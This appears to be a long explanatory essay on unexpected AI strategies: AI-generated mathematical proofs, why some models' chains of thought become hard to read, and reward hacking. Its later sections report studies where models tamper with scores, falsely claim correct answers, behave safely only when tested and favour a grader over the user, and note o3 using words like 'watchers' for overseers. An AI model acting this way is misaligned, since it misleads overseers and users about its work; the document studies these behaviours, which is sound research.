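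The model's chain of thought gives some evidence about how it searched. Shankar, who read it, says that the model spent most of it trying to disprove the conjecture, which was commonly believed to be true. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks Erdős's problems, says that to find the proof, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove it, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know the right part of number theory. Many people met one or two of these conditions, but few if any met all four.

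The disproof therefore uses a familiar idea in an unexpected place. Like move 37, it was something people probably would not have tried but could understand. The model's version was also more complicated than necessary, using many primes where Sawin needed only one.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and another of the authors, suggests measuring how far such a proof was from human reach by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints contain k bits of information and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because without the hints they might have to try all 2^k possibilities. The hint "Look for a counterexample" is only one bit, although it counts for more if everyone believes the conjecture. Gowers thinks the hints for this proof would be fairly short. He guesses that they would be longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's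 proof of a related problem, because it combined several surprising ideas.

### Gowers on breadth and volume

In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noticed that the most famous AI results so far were nearly all examples or counterexamples. He doubts that models have a special talent for these, since mathematicians look for examples of one sort or another in almost all their work. He reasons instead from two strengths they clearly have, which are wide knowledge of mathematics and enough speed to try many ideas that fail. He therefore expects them to do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, none of them especially new, until one works.

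Experts' reactions give this some support. Gowers says they are often amazed at first, then decide that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. This evidence is weak by itself, because people tend to find solutions obvious once they have seen them, a bias Tsimerman warns against when discussing the unit distance proof.

Gowers thinks that models lack a good "nose", a sense of whether an approach is making progress. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them. It also reported that it had reduced the problem to a narrower question, but this stopped being encouraging after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

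The ability to sense which steps are promising matters more when the search has to go deeper. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten plausible continuations. A five-step proof then has 100,000 possible routes, which a fast machine could try, but a 20-step proof has 10²⁰, which is too many. If a mathematician can reject all but two continuations at each step, the 20-step proof has only about a million routes. Gowers suspects that models may be succeeding with methods that are very inefficient by human standards, and that they have not yet reached the problems where those methods fail.

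He gives two reasons why scaling up might not fix this. Published proofs are tidied up, so they leave out the thinking that led to them, including the dead ends. And a system that can try everything gains little from learning what to ignore.

The argument about tidied proofs applies best to pre-training. DeepSeek made the same complaint about written solutions when it trained R1-Zero, and responded by rewarding the model's own attempts. Gowers says that people learn research largely by doing it, and a model trained on outcomes also learns by doing. But a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model solves the problem directly or tries 50 dead ends first. Training favours a selective search only if time or length is limited. Gowers therefore suggests penalising models for exploring too many dead ends, or for taking an answer from the literature, to see whether they then solve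 different kinds of problems.

He thinks models will probably acquire this sense, perhaps soon, and says that he is describing only the situation in early August 2026.

### The release of 6 October

Two months later, OpenAI's release provided a much broader sample. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%, and most of the rest prove or disprove general statements. The run of famous counterexamples that Gowers noticed was therefore not typical of what models can do. This fits his view that models have no special talent for examples, but it removes one reason to think they are weaker at proofs.

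The results in the release also depended heavily on volume. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI says it completely solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all those it tried. In May, in his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, Daniel Litt observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics came from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A person usually chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

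Volume explains any single proof less well. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an average result took 1 to 20 million tokens. If trying an idea takes 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens allow 20,000 ideas. With ten possible continuations at each step, the model could explore every route to a depth of only four steps. Unless most of these proofs were very short, it must have skipped a great many bad routes without trying them. So it probably had some ability to judge which routes were promising, even if a good mathematician's is better.

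The best-known result in the release, the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, needed more computation than this. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function that determine how regularly the primes are spread out. These zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width, only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

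The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to about √x. For x = 10¹⁶, the two bounds are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

Experts were astonished that the theorem could be proved at all. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who proved it would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

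The methods seem less surprising than the theorem. The paper introduces a new *sieve*, a technique for counting numbers that avoid certain factors, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Under "originality", Leech and colleagues quote another reader's verdict of "nothing much", though they add a question mark. If that verdict is right, the proof shows that known methods could prove much more than experts believed. But these reactions came from the first few days, when hardly anyone could have studied 199 pages closely.

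Other proofs in the release used familiar ideas where their inventors had not thought to try them. Roman Sauer, also writing in Proofs and Prompts, describes a personal trick of replacing a *manifold*, a space that may be curved and have any number of dimensions, with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. He then found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

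This is hard to explain as copying alone, because the model had to identify the trick as useful for two very different problems. But mathematicians also reuse tricks. Sauer says that they commonly have only a few, which they apply again and again, and that this one had already surprised him several times by working in unexpected contexts. The difference may be one of scale, since a model has access to everyone's tricks at once. A mathematician might have written either of Sauer's two examples, but no mathematician works across so many fields in such a short time, so whether the strategy is unfamiliar depends on whether we look at a single proof or the whole collection.

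### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the claim to related functions. It is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

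The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has no ordinary paper to go with it. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At 20 pages a day, a person would need 34 years to read that much.

| Result | Length of the proof in ordinary writing |
|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 | Less than a page |
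| Unit distance conjecture (simplified by people) | A few pages |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 199 pages |
| Riemann hypothesis | More than 250,000 pages |

The day after the release, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Two tools verified that the theorem matched the library's existing statement of the hypothesis. Lean's core program and several independently written checkers then accepted every step. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that the hypothesis is true without understanding why it is true.

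Mathematicians have only a rough idea of which tools the proof uses. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On a first look, Tao found that it used much of the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures connecting number theory with other fields, and arithmetic geometry, which studies equations through the shapes they define. Humans developed all of these tools. Nobody has yet explained what is new in the proof, and the groups that checked the code left that for later work.

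The Riemann proof may be long because of how Claude wrote it, rather than because the argument needs so much space. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that two computer-checked versions of the unit distance proof have 14,831 and about 33,000 lines, although they assume the same two earlier results. People also simplified that proof soon after they saw it. The Riemann proof may also contain a lot of background that a paper would cite. But it has more than 1,000 times as many lines as the shorter version of the unit distance proof, so even a drastic simplification could leave it very long.

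We also can't tell from this result how well a model searches when left alone, because Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over several months and may have supplied some of the judgement that Gowers thinks models lack. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt.

Even a careful reader of a written proof may not learn what the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another OpenAI result, about the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof that came with it.

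Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. David Bessis, a former mathematician, argues in Physics World that proofs people can't follow lose much of their value, because the insight a proof gives is often worth more than the theorem. François Charton, who works for an AI company, replies that models could translate Lean proofs back into sketches and lemmas that people can use. Translating the Riemann proof would be a severe test of that idea.

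A proof too long for anyone to read may still contain only familiar ideas. No person could check a long multiplication of million-digit numbers by hand, but it uses only what children learn at school. The Riemann proof is far longer than almost anything mathematicians have written, but that doesn't show that its reasoning is unlike theirs.

### A proof as surprising as the cap-set solution

Gowers says he would be convinced that models had overcome the weakness he described if an AI proof surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the *cap-set problem*. The problem is to find the largest number of points we can choose from a grid with n dimensions and three positions in each direction, without any three lying in a line, if lines may wrap around the edges. The solution far surpassed the previous bounds, and its method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying. A burst of activity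 followed as people learned what the technique could do.

Gowers does not appear to have said whether any result since August meets this test. The quasi-Riemann proof surpassed the previous bounds, but early readers did not describe its method as utterly different from earlier ones. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite it, which shows that the theorem is useful, but not necessarily that its technique is.

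The short proof of Problem 1196 comes closer to meeting Gowers's test in some respects, because it used an approach that specialists had overlooked and that people quickly applied elsewhere. But the proof improved a bound from about 1.4 to 1 in a fairly specialised area. Gowers set his test four months after the proof appeared, so he presumably either thought it fell short or did not have it in mind.

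Gowers points out that an idea in a proof may look original only because nobody has noticed where it appears in the model's training text. He suggests testing what kinds of problems weaker models can solve when they have been partly shielded from the mathematical literature.

The Riemann hypothesis is the most important of these results, but the test can't yet be applied to its proof, because it depends on whether people who understand the method are surprised by it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects it will probably take mathematicians years to extract the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

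## Why does some models' written reasoning stop reading like human language?

Nobody has to understand the text a model writes while working out a proof, even though the finished proof has to satisfy a mathematician or a proof checker. DeepSeek, for example, did not grade R1-Zero's reasoning, so the model could have reasoned in abbreviations or gibberish and still received full marks if its final answer was right.

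A base model learned to reason by predicting human writing, so it probably solves problems best in that kind of text, and a KL penalty slows any departure from it. Both help keep the reasoning readable. But if two ways of writing a step work equally well, they earn the same outcome reward, even if people can read only one of them.

Training can even reinforce meaningless words, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In the earlier example, 4 of 16 answers were correct. Suppose a meaningless word appears in 4 of the 16. On average, one of those four is correct, and its advantage of 1.73 offsets the −0.58 that each of the other three receives. But about a quarter of the time, two or more are correct by chance, and training makes the word more common. Slightly more often, none is correct, and the word becomes rarer. Over thousands of questions, most of these chance changes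 cancel out, but a few words could still become much more or less common.

### Mixing languages

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, as DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, so a chain with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones received 0.9. To test the reward's effect, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion weights with and without it. The version trained with the reward kept to one language, while the other did so less and less as training went on, but the consistent version did about as well at mathematics and slightly worse at programming. A slight drop on one test of one small model is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason, though later papers cite it as a sign of this.

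In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted how many answers to the Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems switched between Chinese and English, ignoring formulas.

| Model | Main kind of post-training | Answers that switch language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and human preferences | 8.8% |
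| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B (later version) | Outcome rewards | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Examples and human preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome rewards and the language reward | 27.1% |

The models trained on outcomes switched languages more than those trained on examples and preferences. But R1-Zero switched less than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek described. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token. They also followed another model through outcome training. It mixed languages more as training went on, and its mixed-language answers tended to score higher than its other answers to the same question, so GRPO reinforced them.

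The researchers then stopped QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English in response to Chinese prompts. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the 500 problems but rose on questions from China's college entrance exam. The model apparently reasons better in Chinese on the exam questions but switches to English anyway. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens may harm a model for reasons unrelated to language.

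Bilingual people would recognise much of this language mixing. In one Chinese sentence, the model wrote the English word "undefined", which is less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives and takes one token instead of two. It also sometimes switched languages completely when it was stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found, in tests with 15 languages, that reasoning models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. QwQ-32B-Preview used Chinese in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts. Models also mixed languages more on harder problems, although they usually gave the final answer in the language of the prompt. Making three models reason only in the Latin alphabet on Hindi logic puzzles raised the number of correct answers by 44 to 115%. *Hidden Language Consistency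 Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that a small model distilled from R1 kept to the language of the prompt in English and Chinese, but not in languages such as Arabic, Swahili and Telugu.

Language mixing is weak evidence of inhuman reasoning. The models move towards the languages that probably dominate their training text, and a person who reads both English and Chinese could follow most of what they write.

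### Odd words in o3

The reasoning of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, is harder to explain. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined it in a joint study that September. According to The Decoder, they found that words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often than in ordinary web text.

Some unusual terms had fairly steady meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, while "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to be associated with breaking rules. Others, including "illusions" and "overshadow", changed meaning from one passage to another and appeared in cryptic phrases like "disclaim illusions".

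In March 2026 OpenAI reported how this vocabulary developed during the part of o3's training that aimed at capability, before any safety training. The model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" at first. It later used these words more often, and more of the uses referred to whatever might be grading or overseeing it, rather than to something within the task. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot the change. An odd use of "scoreboard" is harder to notice than "marinade" in a chemistry problem, because "scoreboard" looks normal in a sentence about scores.

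In five safety tests, the model also used "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. People also extend names to new uses, as when British English speakers call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. The tests deal with oversight, so such words may matter less in the model's reasoning about other subjects.

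A sentence from late in o3's capability training reads "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can only guess that this means someone can look at the conversation. The text resembles hurried private notes more than a foreign language.

A later model also departed from plain English by using words in other scripts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more common when the reasoning had got stuck in repetitive loops. The share did not rise steadily from one model to the next, since it fell slightly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

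### A study of 14 models and its re-run

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the broadest test of readability, comparing 14 models. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each chain of thought, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. R1 made three attempts at each of 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder.

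R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, then returned to coherent text for the final answer. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less readable reasoning, and readability fell as questions became harder.

To test whether the unreadable text was useful, Jose cut chains of thought off where they became too hard to read and had the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the models needed something in the part they lost, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later and left the models less text to work with. A fair comparison needs readable chains cut to the same length. In a later check on QwQ, less readable chains led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after controlling for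 the length of the reasoning.

The results for R1 turned out to have a more basic problem. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can run it, and Jose had used a copy hosted by a company called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a good deal and usually found its reasoning fluent, repeated the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) with the same code and questions but a different host, Novita.

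| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

In Jose's paper, 29.4% of R1's reasoning chains scored above 7. In the re-run, none scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were merely repetitive or awkward.

Targon appears to have been running R1 incorrectly. A badly configured server can make a model produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", in which the words seem almost random. Targon and Novita appear to have used the same compressed version of the weights, so compression alone does not explain the difference. With about 300 answers from each host, the small rise in fully correct answers could be chance, but the drop in incorrect ones probably isn't. On the questions where Targon's chains of thought were least readable, 78% of its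 answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's answers to the same questions.

Two doubts remain. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so nobody can compare either host with an official version. A faulty server should also sometimes garble final answers, but Jose found them coherent.

Jose nevertheless called the re-run "pretty convincing", agreed that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims, and said that GPT-4o had given poor scores to some reasoning that was difficult but readable. But Jose pointed out that unreadable text might still help a model compared with no text, even if readable text would help more. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* does not test that possibility.

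We should therefore not use the R1 scores as evidence about training. Jose thinks the QwQ scores depend less on the host but isn't confident, so they are uncertain too. The re-run does not undermine the other evidence in the same way, because that evidence comes from developers observing their own models. DeepSeek found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and OpenAI observed o3's vocabulary during training.

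### Why would the language change?

Some of the odd text may be a more efficient private language. Developers often penalise long answers because every token costs money, and a model could respond by packing more meaning into each one. For example, "watchers" is shorter than "the people or programs that may check this". Efficiency doesn't explain why a model would repeat a phrase like "disclaim illusions" over and over, though, because repetition doesn't save space.

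Even text that looks compressed may not use fewer tokens. DeepSeek trained V3.2, a later model, with a penalty for length, and its reasoning becomes terser as a chain goes on. In one logic puzzle it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each abbreviation takes two tokens and each full word takes one. A 92-token passage with these abbreviations would have taken 89 tokens without them. The model seems more likely to have been copying how people abbreviate, which saves them effort by using fewer letters, than inventing an efficient code.

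The strange text could also be *leftover habits*. Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that training reinforces whatever accompanied success, whether or not it contributed. Suppose a model works on a hard problem for so long that it starts repeating itself, then solves the problem anyway. Training makes both the repetition and the useful steps more likely. This would explain why odd text is more common on hard questions, where models write for longer.

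Biddulph's main evidence comes from a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Andy Arditi, who had worked on the original experiment, then made it answer immediately. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the instructions did not ask for reasoning.

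Biddulph concludes that the written reasoning had become mostly unnecessary, and attributes the remaining drop to the unfamiliar format. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because if guessing would be right half the time, the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing when it could not write out its reasoning. That reasoning was also in ordinary English, so the experiment is evidence that useless text can remain after training, but not that training makes text unreadable.

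A third explanation is *drift*, in which words change because nothing stops them. Human languages drift too, but people's need to understand each other limits how fast. During outcome training, nobody else reads a model's private reasoning. Unlike a leftover habit, a word that arises through drift may never have been linked with success. For example, training might gradually replace "grader" with "scoreboard" even if both work equally well.

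Safety training may also cause some of the odd language. OpenAI has trained models to reason about written safety rules, using examples as well as rewards. Chains of thought from o3 before its safety training already contain odd terms such as "Redwood", but far fewer long repetitions of phrases like "disclaim illusions". The strangest-looking text from the finished model may therefore be a side effect of safety training, while the changed meanings came from capability training. If so, an explanation that fits one of these habits may be wrong about the other.

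### Telling the explanations apart

To test whether the odd text is an efficient code or a leftover habit, researchers could replace it with plain English of about the same length and let the model continue. Accuracy should fall if the text is a code, because the plain version would hold less information, but should hardly change if it is a habit. A small drop would be hard to interpret, because the model might do worse just from reading reasoning unlike its own. Training the model further on the plain version would show whether the drop lasts.

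Researchers could also train the same base model several times with different random seeds. If the unusual language is a useful code, it should have similar features each time, even if the words differ. Drift should instead produce a different vocabulary in each copy, with no consistent gain in accuracy or brevity. Comparing o3 with later OpenAI models is a poor substitute, because the later models may not have developed their habits independently. GPT-5 also uses "Redwood" loosely, according to the testing organisation METR, but it may have picked this up from o3's reasoning.

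Penalizing length during training would give another clue to the cause. The penalty should remove long repetitions that do nothing and make a private code more common. It should not affect a one-word substitution such as "scoreboard", because undoing the substitution saves no space. Developers would also need to save copies of the model before and after each stage of training, as OpenAI did with o3, to separate the effects of outcome rewards from those of safety training.

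### Why Claude stayed readable

Claude's reasoning has mostly remained ordinary English, and later Claude models outperform o3, so strong reasoning does not require odd language. Researchers disagree about whether Claude also shows that outcome training does not change the language models use in their reasoning.

Some researchers think that reasoning normally drifts away from human language, and that Anthropic's training has prevented this in Claude. Anthropic has said that it rewarded the reasoning itself in models before Claude 4.5. Later models still learned from the reasoning of earlier ones before their outcome training began. In some training episodes, the grading system for several recent models also received their reasoning by accident, so readable text may have earned higher rewards. On this view, no Claude model's reasoning has been as free to drift as R1-Zero's was.

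Others think a model's reasoning will stay readable if it is already clear when outcome training begins, because the clear style leads to correct answers and training keeps reinforcing it. The persona selection model fits this view if a model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's own thinking. Supporters add that the reasoning of models from many other developers is also easier to read than o3's. They also object that pressure on the text can't explain everything, since OpenAI's safety training included examples of reasoning and seems to have made o3's reasoning harder to read.

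That objection is only partly convincing, because training on examples of reasoning about safety rules is different from rewarding clear prose. The other developers' models are weak evidence too, because outsiders rarely know whether those developers trained the reasoning to be readable. A fair test would take several copies of a model that reasons clearly, train some with outcome rewards alone, and train the others with an added reward for clear prose. If only the second group stayed readable, starting with clear reasoning would not be enough to keep it readable.

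### How readable are the models of late 2026?

People outside the companies can't answer this for most of the strongest models, because developers usually hide the reasoning. The programmer Armin Ronacher noted in August 2026 that open-weight models do show their reasoning, which can be long and confusing. Developers of closed models sometimes publish examples, such as the reasoning behind OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Arul Shankar was able to follow that reasoning, but one published example from a successful proof is weak evidence of how the model usually reasons.

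Newer research also tests whether a reader can use the reasoning, not just whether its wording is odd. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models incomplete chains of thought from 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the task. Across 84,000 chains and three tasks, chains from the best-performing and the most efficient models helped the weaker models least.

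A strong model may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs but it does not, as experts do in notes to themselves. Its reasoning could then become harder to follow even if every word were plain English.

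## When is an unexpected strategy only a flaw in the scoring?

Some strategies look inhuman only because they earn a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's move 37 and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart. In both cases, training found an unexpected way to earn reward.

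### Why people miss the gap

Krakovna and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over, which raised that face and was much easier than stacking.

A person given this job would know what the height was supposed to measure, but training uses only the measured height. Training reinforces loopholes, like other unusual methods, most strongly where the usual methods often fail, so we should expect the most reward hacking on tasks that a system can't yet do well.

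Designers usually check a rule by imagining how someone would follow it, and they tend to imagine a person who shares their goals. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the faulty assumptions are often about details the designer never considered. They also expect the problem to grow as training improves, because a strong system will find intricate loopholes that a weak one may miss.

### A boat, a pyramid and a game of hide-and-seek

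CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress in the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company's researchers trained a program on these points because they assumed a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

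The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so the comparison doesn't rule out that they might have found the lagoon if they had been playing for points. The game also awarded points for steps along the way. If the system had been rewarded only for its finishing position, circling would have earned it nothing, but learning might have taken much longer, as it did in Dota.

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play it with an *evolution strategy*, an alternative to standard reinforcement learning that also uses only the score. They made 798 copies of a network, made small random changes to each copy's weights, and had the copies play the game. They then combined the changes from the 50 best copies and repeated the process.

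One network learned to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was nearby. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to replace the lost life, so the network kept doing it. Another network finished the first level and then hopped around in a way that looked random. The game failed to move on to the next level, the cubes started blinking, and the score climbed to nearly a million. This second network triggered the glitch in only 8 of 30 test games.

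The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have found these tricks. Players on an Atari forum disagreed, in a discussion started by mckafka99 (2018). One recalled triggering the blinking bug several times years earlier, but never reliably, and dying before they could use it. They also described two ways of luring an enemy to its death for unlimited points, one of them very similar to the network's. Another player reproduced the bug on a real console after seeing the network do it. The first player shared these memories only after the news, so they are weak evidence, but the tricks were probably less new than the headlines suggested.

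The hide-and-seek experiment is more complicated because both teams kept learning. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Players could grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. After that, hiders earned 1 point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite score, and neither team earned points for using boxes or ramps.

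| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto boxes and ride them to the shelter |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

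According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the researchers weren't surprised by the first four stages and thought play would develop no further. They were surprised when seekers began riding boxes, or "box surfing". This worked because players could push themselves along even when they were off the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and move forward with it.

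Two other tricks exploited errors in how the simulator handled collisions. Hiders permanently removed ramps by pushing them through the walls at a certain angle, according to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*. Seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to Packt Hub.

In all of these cases the flaw was in the simulated world. The score was correct, since the hiders were hidden or the seekers could see them. Whether box surfing is a mistake depends on what the researchers wanted. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth stage of growing skill, but also list it among the ways their players exploited inaccuracies in the environment.

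One practical test is whether the designers would change the scoring or the environment after seeing the strategy. Nobody changed the rules of Go because of move 37. In hide-and-seek, some hiders grabbed a box and ran away with it endlessly, so the researchers added a penalty for leaving the arena. The KataGo attacks fell on both sides of this test, since the researchers blocked wins that came from early passing but accepted wins that came from capturing rings of stones. The test classifies a strategy by the designers' reaction, so it doesn't show whether the strategy is unlike a human one.

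### Loopholes set for language models

Language models differ from these game-playing programs because they have read a great deal about what people want, and about cheating. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether outcome training would teach them to use loopholes anyway. Its researchers built four "vulnerability games", which IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes:

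- **Behaving well only when tested.** Harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. Models learned to act safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it didn't.
- **Grading their own answers.** Models answered questions and reported whether they were right, with only occasional audits. They learned to say they were right regardless.
- **Gaming a measure of quality.** The reward for a summary depended on how many word sequences it shared with a reference text. Models produced summaries that scored well but were less useful or coherent.
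- **Tampering with the score.** Models submitted computer code in a file that also contained a field for the score. They learned to change the score instead of solving the problem.

Rare audits fail because a false claim still scores higher on average than admitting a mistake. Suppose a model scores 1 for claiming to be right, −1 instead if an audit exposes the claim as false, and 0 for admitting a mistake. If audits happen with probability a, a false claim scores (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a on average. With audits 10% of the time, that is 0.8, and it stays above 0 until audits reach 50%.

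The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to cheat. In the self-grading and test-recognition games, they first found the exploit by chance, and training then reinforced it. In the summary game, training rewarded the exploit from the start. The models' ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only that measure would have seen nothing wrong.

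IBM Research says the exploits behave like general skills that carry over broadly to new tasks, while the study's abstract describes the transfer as "structured but limited". Other models also picked up the exploits when they learned by copying a cheating model's outputs. In several cases, the exploits were harder to remove from models that had learned them through rewards than from models that had copied them.

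How readily cheating spreads to new problems also seems to depend on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI's researchers had more trouble than expected getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning. When they instead trained models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models went on to cheat on other programming problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did.

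### Does the model aim at the grader?

A model can use one loophole out of habit without considering how anyone will grade it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) look for a broader tendency they call *reward-seeking*, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text beside the request indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 ignored the user and tried to satisfy the grader.

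Reward-seeking is usually invisible, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user act identically whenever the grader rewards helping the user. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed:

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world. In it, the grader prefers one style of code, for example double quotation marks, while another authority prefers single ones. The other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or, for comparison, European law.
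2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to copy.
3. They had both copies write code and calculated the *grader gap*: the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, minus the share when the other authority does.

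A positive gap means the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. If the documents had given only the grader's preference, a helpful model might have assumed users wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four tests.

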